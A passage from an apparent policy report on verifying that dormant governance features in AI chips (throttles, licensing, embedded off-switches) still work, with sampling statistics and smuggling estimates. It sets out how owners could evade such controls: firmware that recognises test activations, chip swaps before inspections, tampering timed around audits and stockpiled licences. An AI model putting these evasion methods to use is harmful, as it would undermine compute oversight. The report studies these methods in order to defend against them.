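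A simpler solution is to publish the design of the lock and keep the rest of the chip secret. Huang favours open designs because an inspector does not know what a secret design should contain. The throttle would be harder to publish because it is inside the arithmetic units, which the manufacturer has the most reason to protect. An inspector who had only the lock's design would not know whether its control line reached the throttle.

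## What does a limited test activation add?

A limited test activation switches the feature on briefly, or only in part, and checks the result. Inspection and attestation can show what condition a chip is in, but not whether it will slow down when the regulator orders it to. Nobody is known to have tried a test activation on an AI chip, so the best evidence comes from other systems that stay idle until an emergency, such as shutdown valves and public warning systems.

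### Four kinds of test

The mildest test is a signed command that only changes a status value. The regulator might tell chip 4,471 to change the value from 0 to 1, then ask for a signed report containing the new value. A correct report shows that the command reached the chip and that the chip accepted a genuine signature. Unlike an ordinary self-test, this also tests the route a real order would take. But the command doesn't activate the throttle, so a chip with a cut control line would still pass.

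A stronger test applies the restriction to a dummy workload, a calculation that the verifier supplies and whose result nobody needs. The regulator licenses the chip for half of the calculation. When the allowance runs out, the chip should stop or slow down. If the throttle cuts performance to 1%, a calculation that normally takes two seconds should take 101 seconds, with one for the licensed half and 100 for the rest. This result would show that the meter, the control line and the throttle all work.

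The regulator could also briefly activate the feature on a few chips that are doing real work. It might choose 20 chips at random, send each an activation command that expires after ten minutes, and measure how much the work slows. This could expose faults that appear only at normal temperatures or with the owner's software.

A full drill also includes the people. Officials authorise the order, the key holders meet to sign it, and staff send it to every owner, including those with offline sites. The owners deliver it to their chips, the verifier confirms that the chips have slowed down, and the regulator issues licences to restore them. To limit the disruption, the regulator could send the order to 10,000 chips but slow only 100 of them, while the rest only change a status value.

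| Test | Presence | Connection | Function | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status value | Yes, unless an imitation replies | No | Signature check only | No, only the route to the chip |
| Dummy workload | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chip treats real work the same way | No |
| Brief activation on a few chips | Yes, for those chips | Yes, for those chips | Yes, for those chips | No, only a small part |
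| Full drill | Yes, for the chips it slows | Yes, for the chips it slows | Yes, for the chips it slows | Yes, for owners who take part |

### What only a full drill would find

The United States held its first nationwide test of the Emergency Alert System on 9 November 2011. The system lets the president address the country through radio and television stations, which pass the message from one to the next. *Emergency Alerting* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only 61% of broadcasters and cable operators had sent in the required results by January 2013. Of those, 82% had received the alert and 61% had passed it on. The government thus had confirmation of receipt from about half of all broadcasters and cable operators.

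Reception of the test message ranged from 6% in Oregon to 100% in Delaware. Some equipment had failed, but inspecting one station's equipment would not have revealed the other problems. Poor sound quality garbled the message as it travelled, and some stations were monitoring the wrong source because their assignments were out of date. A chip regulator could have a similar problem if its records listed the previous owners of resold chips.

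GAO warned that without regular national tests, no one could be sure the system would work when the president needed it. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Releases Its Initial Findings* (2016) covers a nationwide test held in September 2016, almost five years after the first.

Some problems would appear only at full scale. In one calculation, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. A trial on 100 chips would need only two or three per second, so it would not show whether the licensing service could handle the full load.

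A drill also depends on chip owners cooperating. The same paper points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown locations. A smuggler could ignore both the drill and the real order. The paper proposes requiring licenses from the day of sale, so that a chip stops working if it receives no new license.

### How shutdown valves are tested

An emergency shutdown valve normally stays open and may sit idle for years. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, explain that engineers can hardly detect a fault while the valve is open. Closing it completely would be a better test, but this often means shutting down the plant, which is expensive and adds risks. Operators therefore use partial-stroke testing, closing the valve by about 15–20% and then reopening it. This shows whether the valve is stuck without stopping the plant.

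Rausand and Lundteigen show how to estimate how many faults this test misses. In their example, 48% of dangerous faults prevent or delay the start of the valve's movement, and the test can find all of these. Another 24% make the valve close too slowly, and the test can find 70% of them. It cannot find the remaining 28%, in which the valve stops before it is fully closed or leaks afterwards. The test can therefore find about 65% of dangerous faults, or about 58% after allowing for unreliable test equipment.

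HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives other reasons why tests miss faults. A test would use up some parts, such as canisters of powder for suppressing explosions. A chip feature that worked by permanently burning a fuse would have the same problem. Tests can also miss failures in redundant channels, because a working part can hide a broken one.

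An ordinary test could miss partial tampering in the off-switch design with thousands of blocks per chip, because the blocks are redundant. If an owner had disabled 9,000 of 10,000 blocks, the other 1,000 could still stop the chip, so it would pass the test. The owner would then have only those 1,000 left to disable to unlock the chip. To detect this, the verifier could withhold the licence from one block at a time during a dummy workload. At one second per block, testing all 10,000 would take just under three hours.

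### How many faults would stay hidden?

Safety engineers estimate the chance that an idle device has a hidden fault from how often faults occur and how well the tests find them. Just before a test, that chance is about

c × r × t + (1 − c) × r × T

Here r is the fault rate per year, t is the years between tests, T is the years since the device was last known to be fully working, and c is the coverage, or the share of faults the test can find. The first term counts detectable faults that have appeared since the last test. The second counts faults the test cannot find, which have built up over all T years.

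If r is 2% and the feature has been dormant for five years, with an annual test that finds 70% of faults, the chance of a hidden fault is 1.4% + 3%, or 4.4%. Without tests, it would be about 9.5%. (Multiplying 2% by five gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts some chips twice.) Among 10,000 chips, the tests would reduce the expected number with hidden faults from about 950 to 440.

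Testing more often would add little. Monthly tests with the same coverage would leave a 3.1% chance of a fault, whereas annual tests with 95% coverage would leave 2.4%. A regulator would therefore gain more from an annual dummy workload that exercises the throttle than from a monthly status check.

Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the average chance over the period, which is half as high (2.2% in this example). The average makes sense for a plant where an emergency could happen at any time. A regulator that expects activation late in the dormant period should use the higher figure.

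Plants can use partial tests either to improve safety or to save money by doing full tests less often. A regulator might be tempted to postpone full drills because the status checks keep passing. Faults that only a full drill can find would then keep building up.

### Why tampering breaks the model

The formula treats faults as independent, but an owner can alter a whole fleet at once. If each of 10,000 chips has an independent 4.4% chance of a fault, the number of faulty chips will almost certainly be between 380 and 500. If there is a 4.4% chance that the owner has altered every chip, the expected number is the same, but all 10,000 could be faulty. The rate r would also change over time, since owners have more reason to tamper when activation looks likely.

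An owner can also choose when to tamper. If the regulator tests every 1 January, a random fault stays hidden for six months on average, while an owner who tampers on 2 January has almost a year before the next test. If the change is in firmware, the owner may be able to reverse it each December and pass every test.

Rehman's objection to predictable audits applies here too. If the regulator tests at random, with a 1-in-365 chance each day, it still runs about one test a year, but an owner who alters the chips for 30 days has an 8% chance of being caught. That is better than zero, but it may be too low to deter tampering by itself.

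Finally, the valve calculations often assume that test conditions match those of a real emergency. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption in its diesel cars.

### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an emissions test, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Regulators used standard, published driving cycles, so the engineers knew what pattern to look for. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected a test and reduced them in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that, with the controls reduced, the 2.0-litre models emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the 3.0-litre models up to nine times as much.

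The cheating began with the 2009 models and became more sophisticated. In 2014 the engineers activated a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test. They installed it in existing cars through software updates that the company presented as improvements.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in March 2014 by testing cars on the road. Volkswagen spent more than 18 months suggesting innocent technical causes. It eventually agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to test its cars in use with portable equipment.

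A week after formally accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA sent manufacturers a letter telling them to expect extra tests under conditions that drivers might meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). It also reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request.

Altered firmware might recognise a dummy workload by its calculation, the test key or the scheduled date, and slow the chip only during the test. A car's software can recognise a published driving cycle in a similar way. The verifier could vary the calculation, decide for itself which chips to test and when, and confirm the slowdown with an electricity meter outside the chip. Testing chips during real work would be better still.

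The test command should also look exactly like a real order. One way to do this would be to give every activation command an expiry time, which the regulator would renew in a real activation but not in a test. If tests always lasted ten minutes, altered firmware could obey for ten minutes and then return the chip to full speed. The length would therefore have to vary, and a few tests should last for hours.

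### Interruptions and accidental lockouts

A test may cost little in lost computing time. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, slowing 10,000 chips for ten minutes would cost about $5,000. But in a large training run, chips often wait for one another, so slowing just 20 of them could cost almost as much. To reduce this loss, the owner could move the work of those 20 chips to spares once the regulator had chosen them, and leave the chosen chips running a copy so that the test still used a realistic workload.

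A chip that fails to recover would cost more. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a faulty timer that leaves a valve closed after a partial test. If one chip in 1,000 stayed locked after a drill on 10,000 chips, the owner would lose the use of ten chips, worth about $360,000 in total, until somebody unlocked them. In the *Embedded Off-Switches* design, every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a power cut during a drill could leave chips locked until new licences arrived. The paper suggests delivering licences through backup channels, such as satellite links or storage devices that staff carry to the site.

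People can also turn a drill into a real activation by mistake. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile during an exercise. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the official alert systems. The employee who sent the warning believed the threat was real, and the agency did not require a second officer to confirm it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

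A chip regulator should therefore require at least two people to approve each command and have the cancellation ready before the drill starts. The staff must know it is a drill, but the chips should have no way to distinguish it from a real activation. It would also be sensible to start with a few chips and wait for them to recover before continuing.

### Keys, and what a cheating owner could learn

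Every drill that uses the real activation key gives someone a chance to steal or misuse it. A separate test key that could only change a status value would be much safer, but altered firmware could recognise the test key. A regulator could use the test key for frequent checks and the real key for occasional drills. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, and giving different batches of chips different keys, which would limit the damage from a theft.

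The paper also warns that destroying every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips in its scheme. If the feature were still dormant, the same loss would leave the chips running without restriction, because nobody could ever activate the feature. A test activation would reveal the loss before the government needed the feature.

Test activations could also help an owner who wants to cheat, because they supply the genuine command needed to try out a tampering method. If each command worked only once and on one chip, the owner could not repeat the experiment but would still learn from the first attempt. This is a good reason to keep such activations rare and to let the regulator choose which chips to test.

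### Would owners see drills as activation by stages?

Some owners would probably treat a test activation as the first step towards permanent control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If a foreign regulator had slowed H20s for ten minutes, even as a test, it would have confirmed those suspicions.

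Advance consent would answer part of the objection. Nvidia, for example, supports diagnostic and monitoring software that customers agree to use. A sales contract or export licence could limit how often drills happen and how long they last, and set the owner's compensation if a chip stays locked. The owner would consent to the programme as a whole, so the regulator could still hold each drill without warning. Nvidia would probably still object to the throttle itself, which it calls a permanent flaw.

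Manufacturers could run the first trials on their own chips before involving any customer. Trials might also settle arguments about what is feasible, like the one over the Chip Security Act's location checks.

A public log could show that the regulator had kept to the agreed limits. It would record every command, the number of chips affected, and when each restriction ended. The regulator would have to wait until after each test to publish the details, so as not to warn owners, but it could publish a hash of the command beforehand so that nobody could change the record later without detection. Owners could compare the log with their own records and report any missing command.

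Neither consent nor a log can remove the concern entirely, because a successful drill does make activation easier. A first drill held during a political debate about activation could also encourage tampering. Starting drills soon after the chips are sold, and continuing them on the agreed terms regardless of politics, would give owners less reason to think that activation was near.

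## How many chips must be checked, and how much tampering can be tolerated?

A verifier cannot expect dormant governance features to work on every chip in a large fleet when they are activated. Some will have failed through wear, and some owners will probably have tampered with theirs. Before choosing how many chips to check, the verifier has to decide how many failures it could accept at activation.

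### A threshold of 10,000 chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That goal is for an active off-switch, but it is a reasonable starting point for a dormant feature too. At about $36,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $360 million, which is within the budget of the covert $1 billion project that the paper treats as the main threat. They would be 1% of a fleet of one million chips.

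Tampering with 1% of chips would probably be tolerable if the tampered chips were scattered. A thousand owners with ten unrestricted chips each could not easily train a large model together, because training depends on fast links between chips. The same 10,000 chips in one data centre would be far more dangerous. One H100 would need about 115,000 days for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, based on figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A cluster of 10,000 could finish it in 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

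Activation would also make such a cluster more powerful relative to everyone else. If the order slowed the other 990,000 chips to 1% of their performance, as in RAND's version of offline licensing, they would together have the computing power of 9,900 normal chips. The 10,000 tampered chips would then have slightly more computing power than the rest of the fleet combined.

A limit set as a number of chips allows more computing power as chips improve. Conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200s is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s are equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. It would be safer to set the limit in computing power and recalculate the number of chips for each generation.

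### The size of the sample

Let f be the share of chips that owners have tampered with, and s the test's sensitivity, meaning the share of tampered chips it detects. A randomly chosen chip then has a probability of f × s of revealing tampering. The chance that n chips all fail to reveal it is (1 − f × s)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is

1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

| Share tampered with (f) | Sensitivity (s) | Chips to test for 95% confidence | Chips to test for 99% confidence |
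|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 459 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

For 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is close to 3 divided by f × s. This doesn't depend on fleet size, so if owners have tampered with 1% of their chips, 299 perfect tests are enough for a fleet of one million or ten million. But a fixed number of tampered chips, such as 10,000, is a smaller share of a larger fleet and therefore takes more tests to detect. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Of that stock, 10,000 would be less than 0.05%, and the verifier would need about 6,600 perfect tests.

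These numbers are manageable for a test that leaves the chip working. *Embedded Off-Switches* also recommends taking apart a statistical sample of newly made chips, which is much more expensive. Destroying 299 chips would cost about $11 million, and destroying 2,995 would cost about $108 million.

Owners may have tampered with some chips even if a sample contains no altered ones. If they had altered 5,000 of the million chips, a sample of 299 would include none of them 22% of the time.

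The formula also assumes that the test has an independent chance of detecting tampering on each tampered chip, which may be wrong. A test with 50% sensitivity might always detect one method of tampering and never detect another. An owner who used the second method on all 10,000 chips would escape detection no matter how many chips the verifier tested. Splitting the sample between tests that work differently would give some protection against this.

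If the verifier knows where the chips are, it can also sample each large cluster separately. In a fleet of 100 clusters of 10,000 chips, one perfect test per cluster would always expose an owner who had altered a whole cluster. If each test detected an altered chip 50% of the time, five tests per cluster would expose that owner 97% of the time. But an owner could alter chips at many sites and bring them together later, so the verifier would also want a fleet-wide sample and a report whenever large numbers of chips move.

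### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit proposed this kind of random inspection in 2023 to catch secret training runs. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model the chip was training. An inspector who later examined even one chip from a forbidden run could use its snapshot to expose the run.

The calculation is almost the same, except that the share of an owner's chips that took part in the run replaces f, and the chance that a given chip saved a snapshot replaces s. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to sample 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run 13 times larger, they would have to sample only 60 a year, because the run would occupy many more of the owner's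 chips.

The inspector could visit the data centre, or the owner could remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site. The inspector would check that the serial number matched the chip requested, read the snapshots, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that is hard to hide. That may be true of a cut control line, but altered firmware or a copied key would leave no such damage.

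Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. About 232 inspectors could then cover a world with ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. At 1,000 chips a year, one person could check 299 chips in less than four months, but tracing a control line inside a chip would take far longer than reading a log.

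Several owners could also collude, each contributing a few chips to a shared run. A government could organise this with tampered chips, using so few from each company that no company's sample looked suspicious. Shavit proposes sampling all the owners as though they were a single owner, which takes many more inspections.

### False alarms

Intact chips can also fail a check. If 0.1% of them did, testing one million intact chips would produce 1,000 false alarms. The 0.1% is an assumption, since there is no established error rate for checks on a dormant feature.

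The more common tampering is, the more the verifier should trust a failed test. If owners had tampered with 10,000 of the million chips and the test detected all of them, about 91% of the chips that failed would have been tampered with. If owners had tampered with only 100, the figure would be about 9%.

Testing a sample produces fewer false alarms, but they can still be misleading. A sample of 299 intact chips would include at least one false alarm 26% of the time. A sample of 2,995 intact chips would include at least one 95% of the time, and a sample of that size has the same 95% chance of catching real tampering with 0.1% of the fleet. The verifier could therefore learn very little from a single failure in the larger sample.

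If the errors are random, repeating the test would clear all but about one of the 1,000 honest chips. Errors with a lasting cause, such as a past repair, would show up again, so the second test should use a different method.

Requiring two failures also lets more tampered chips pass. If two independent tests each detect half of the tampered chips, only a quarter will fail both, so the first sample has to grow from 598 chips to 1,197. A more accurate second test would avoid most of this loss, and it could be slower because few chips would need it.

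Fault records can explain many of the remaining failures and show what pattern to expect. At a 0.1% error rate, an owner with 10,000 chips should have about 10 false alarms, and chance alone would produce 30 or more only about once in four million cases. An owner with 30 failures has probably either tampered with the chips or received a bad batch. If the batch was bad, other companies' chips from it should also be failing.

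### Pings or inspections?

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares inspections with remote checks only as ways to find chips diverted to a forbidden country. It assesses whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals, or "pings", meet all four criteria.

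The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspections to follow up on its leads, and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

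That result is strong evidence that pings are better value across the costs and smuggling rates the researchers tried, but weaker evidence about anything the model left out, because all 10 million scenarios share the same basic assumptions. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

Location pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so a ping could not show which of two neighbouring data centres held a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that pings provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

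The cost comparison does not apply to a dormant throttle, because pings cannot detect a cut control line. CSET would use inspections mainly to investigate leads, but a cut line produces no lead, so the verifier would have to inspect some chips it had no reason to suspect.

### Chips missing from the register

A random sample can include only chips that the verifier knows about, so Shavit proposes a directory of each chip's owner. The directory would start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Whoever held the chips at each later stage would be responsible for any that disappeared. Owners would report resales and losses, and random inspections would test whether the directory was still accurate.

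CNAS (2025) proposed a step in this direction. Companies would notify the Commerce Department whenever they exported, re-exported, or transferred ownership of controlled AI chips.

Epoch AI quotes reporting that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is five times the 10,000-chip threshold. An inspector who sampled only the 86,000 could find no tampering even if the other chips had been altered.

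Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Huang's answers as evasive.

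Outside estimates vary widely. The table gives the central figures and 90% ranges that Epoch AI lists for its own estimate, an earlier one by CNAS, and one by an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
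| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI combined two approaches. One added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, about 157,000 chips, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other estimated the Chinese resale market from the number of sellers and how much each sold. The largest uncertainty is what share of diversion has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

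Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Much less shows up in individual documents. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and says such counts almost certainly understate the total.

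Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips is 47 times the threshold, but many of these chips may be scattered. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A verifier would need to know whether anyone was combining such orders into a large cluster, and a sample of registered chips would not show this.

### Chips swapped before an inspection

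An owner can also show the inspector something other than the chips in use. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the use of non-functional replica servers to pass compliance inspections while the real chips are elsewhere. The inspector could expose a replica by switching it on and asking for a report signed with the registered chip's key.

Working spares are harder to detect. An owner might keep some intact chips and swap them for altered ones before a visit. Serial numbers and keys protect against this if the inspector asks for particular chips, because a spare has a different identity. They don't if the owner chooses which chips to present or can copy a key. An inspector who named the chips only on arrival would leave the owner little time for a swap. Video inspections offer weaker protection because, as IAPS warns, owners could stage them or generate the footage with AI.

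### What to do about a failed or missing chip

A missing chip should count as a failed one until the owner accounts for it. Otherwise, an owner could declare any tampered chip lost as soon as the inspector asked for it. If owners could not produce 3 of the 299 sampled chips, the best estimate would be that 10,000 chips, or 1% of the fleet, were missing. But the true number could plausibly be between about 2,000 and 29,000, so the verifier should enlarge the sample before drawing conclusions. Shavit would investigate if one owner lost a large number of chips, and would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

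An investigation could start with the failed chip's neighbours. If an owner had altered 10% of the chips in a cluster, perfect tests on 29 more chips from that cluster would have a 95% chance of finding another altered one. The verifier should also keep the failed chip as evidence, which would stop the owner from using it somewhere else.

Replacement is the simplest remedy when few chips fail. But replacing 1,000 chips wrongly flagged as tampered with would cost about $36 million, and honest owners would reasonably object to paying. Replacing 10,000 might not be finished before activation.

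Limiting network links is faster and directly reduces the danger of a large cluster. The verifier could require the owner to split suspect chips into groups of 100, with only slow connections between groups. The chips could still do smaller jobs. Inspectors can check cables and switches more easily than circuits inside a chip, but they would have to watch for compromised devices passing training results between groups.

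If nobody can establish whether a chip's governance feature works, the verifier can monitor the chip's electricity use from outside. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full power need about 7 megawatts before cooling. An electricity meter at the site would show whether a suspect cluster was running after the owner had agreed to shut it down, even if every chip reported that it was off. The meter could not show what the chips were computing, so this works better for enforcing a complete shutdown than a limit on particular kinds of work. For unregistered chips, the verifier would first have to find the site, and unexplained electricity use might be one of the few clues.

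## Can chips be designed so that tampering shows or stops them working?

A dormant throttle can fail unnoticed because the chip's ordinary work does not depend on it. A designer can change this by choosing what the chip does when it receives no message from the regulator.

A chip that is permitted by default runs freely until someone orders it to restrict itself, so an owner who has removed the feature or blocks the order keeps a working chip. A chip that is restricted by default runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so blocking the regulator's messages stops it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider permission that expires unless renewed the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner controls which messages reach it.

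However, restricting chips by default does not expose every kind of tampering. An owner who has disabled the throttle can keep requesting permission that the chip no longer needs. How much tampering a design reveals depends on how closely it ties permission to the chip's ordinary work.

### Licensing from the day of sale

A government could require licences from the day of sale and at first grant every request automatically. The licensing system would then run all the time, and only the restrictive policy would be dormant. To activate that policy, the regulator would stop renewing some licences or attach conditions to them.

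Petrie's 2024 firmware design shows how existing chips could be made to stop computing without a valid licence. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence and checks the signature, the chip's name, the allowance of clock cycles, and whether the licence number is higher than any it has already used. If these checks pass, the chip permanently records the number and starts counting down the allowance. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing.

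Years of automatic renewals could use up the chip's small permanent memory, because the most secure way to record used licences is to burn a fuse for each one. With 100 spare fuses and eight-day licences, the chip would run out after about two years. Frequent restarts would use up the fuses faster, because switching the chip off cancels the rest of its current licence. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but chips would then take longer to stop after the regulator ended renewals.

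Petrie also describes a version that needs no such record. At each start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. A server could sign replies immediately for approved chips. This version seems better suited to licensing from the day of sale, although every restart depends on reaching the regulator.

Owners could also stockpile numbered licences. If a chip sat idle 10% of the time and the regulator kept issuing licences on schedule, the owner would build up about 36 unused days of licences a year. After two years, the chip could run for more than two months after renewals stopped. The regulator could limit this by requiring proof of use. If it never let a chip hold more than two unfinished eight-day licences, the chip could run for at most about 15 days after renewals stopped.

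### What a renewal shows

A renewal may reveal nothing about the chip, because the owner could request licences for a chip that no longer exists. To make each renewal a useful check, the regulator would require a signed attestation report with the request. The report would show which licence the chip last used, and that the chip still had its governance firmware and rollback protection was set.

The licence number can help reveal tampering because it should rise at a predictable rate as the chip is used. A chip that worked continuously for 30 days would use about four eight-day licences. If an electricity meter showed a month of heavy use but the chip had used only one licence, the chip's usage meter would probably be faulty or altered.

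A licence renewal, like any attestation report, cannot show that the line to the throttle is intact. The regulator could run a small test activation by delaying a few randomly chosen renewals to see whether those chips stopped. Each restart is also a test, since an intact chip should do no work until it has a licence. But only the owner would see the result of a restart, and a dishonest owner would not report a failure.

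Accidental faults are easier to find than deliberate tampering. If a chip loses the regulator's public key or can no longer check signatures, it stops working and the owner complains. The exceptions are a throttle that is stuck open and a meter that has stopped counting. Both could go unnoticed as long as licences kept arriving.

Routine renewals provide much more evidence of readiness than an occasional drill. They use the regulator's real signing key, licensing service and owner records at full scale, so an outdated address would cause a problem within days. However, they do not test the decision to refuse a licence, which the regulator's staff might never have made after four years of automatic approvals.

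### Embedded off-switches

In the firmware design, an owner only has to defeat one licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of separate checks, in small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block also does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, so removing a block would also remove something the chip needs.

Each block works independently:

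1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its essential logic does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner sends to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the essential logic stops again at zero.

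The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. An owner could still build up a large allowance by loading licences while the chip is idle, so the designer should cap how much each block can hold.

The regulator's public key is part of the block's wiring, so nobody can change it by accident or through an update. But the regulator could not replace a compromised key on chips it had already approved for sale.

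The security blocks hold no secret key, so an owner cannot steal one, but the blocks also cannot sign their requests. The regulator would receive a random number and could not tell whether a security block or an ordinary computer had produced it. A renewal would therefore be weak evidence that the blocks were intact, unless the chip's separate attestation key signed the whole batch of numbers. The design relies mainly on the chip being difficult to run without its blocks.

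Suppose an owner had to alter 10,000 blocks and each alteration had a 99.9% chance of succeeding without damaging the chip. The attempt would work on about one chip in 22,000. At 99.99%, it would work on 37% of chips, so the protection depends heavily on how reliable alterations could become. The paper recommends placing the security circuitry right next to the essential logic, where a mistake would be more likely to ruin the chip.

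Thousands of identical blocks would also share any design flaw. The paper therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some with different cryptography and some with none. A block without cryptography might share 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them. After 100 licences, an owner might know half the bits. Forging another licence would then take about 33 million guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

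### Would 10,000 blocks fit?

The arithmetic in the paper's area estimate is correct. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand of these checkers would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

That is a share of transistors, and the share of area could be larger because memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors per block may not be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. Some of that protection keeps secret keys from leaking, which matters less for blocks that hold only a public key. Those blocks would still need to resist induced errors. Even if each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

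Fitting the blocks into the chip's layout may be harder than finding space for them. Reliability also matters because a faulty block can stop an honest owner's chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure.

Owners of offline sites might worry that someone could hide confidential data in the random numbers. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send out about 16 kilobytes per renewal, and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

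### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts one or more AI chips inside a secure enclosure with a separate guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chips passes through this processor, which can monitor the chips' work, sign reports about it, and block anything the current rules forbid.

The rules can change after the chip is sold. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. A dormant FlexHEG could start with rules that allow everything. The regulator would activate it by issuing stricter rules, and an owner who ignored them would lose use of the chip within three months. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, wants authorities to be able to update the rules about every ten minutes so that they can respond to an emergency.

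Updates can also reach offline sites. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests putting a minimum rule version in each licence and delivering the licence through a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Embedded off-switches could not use such a link alone, because they have to send out their random numbers first.

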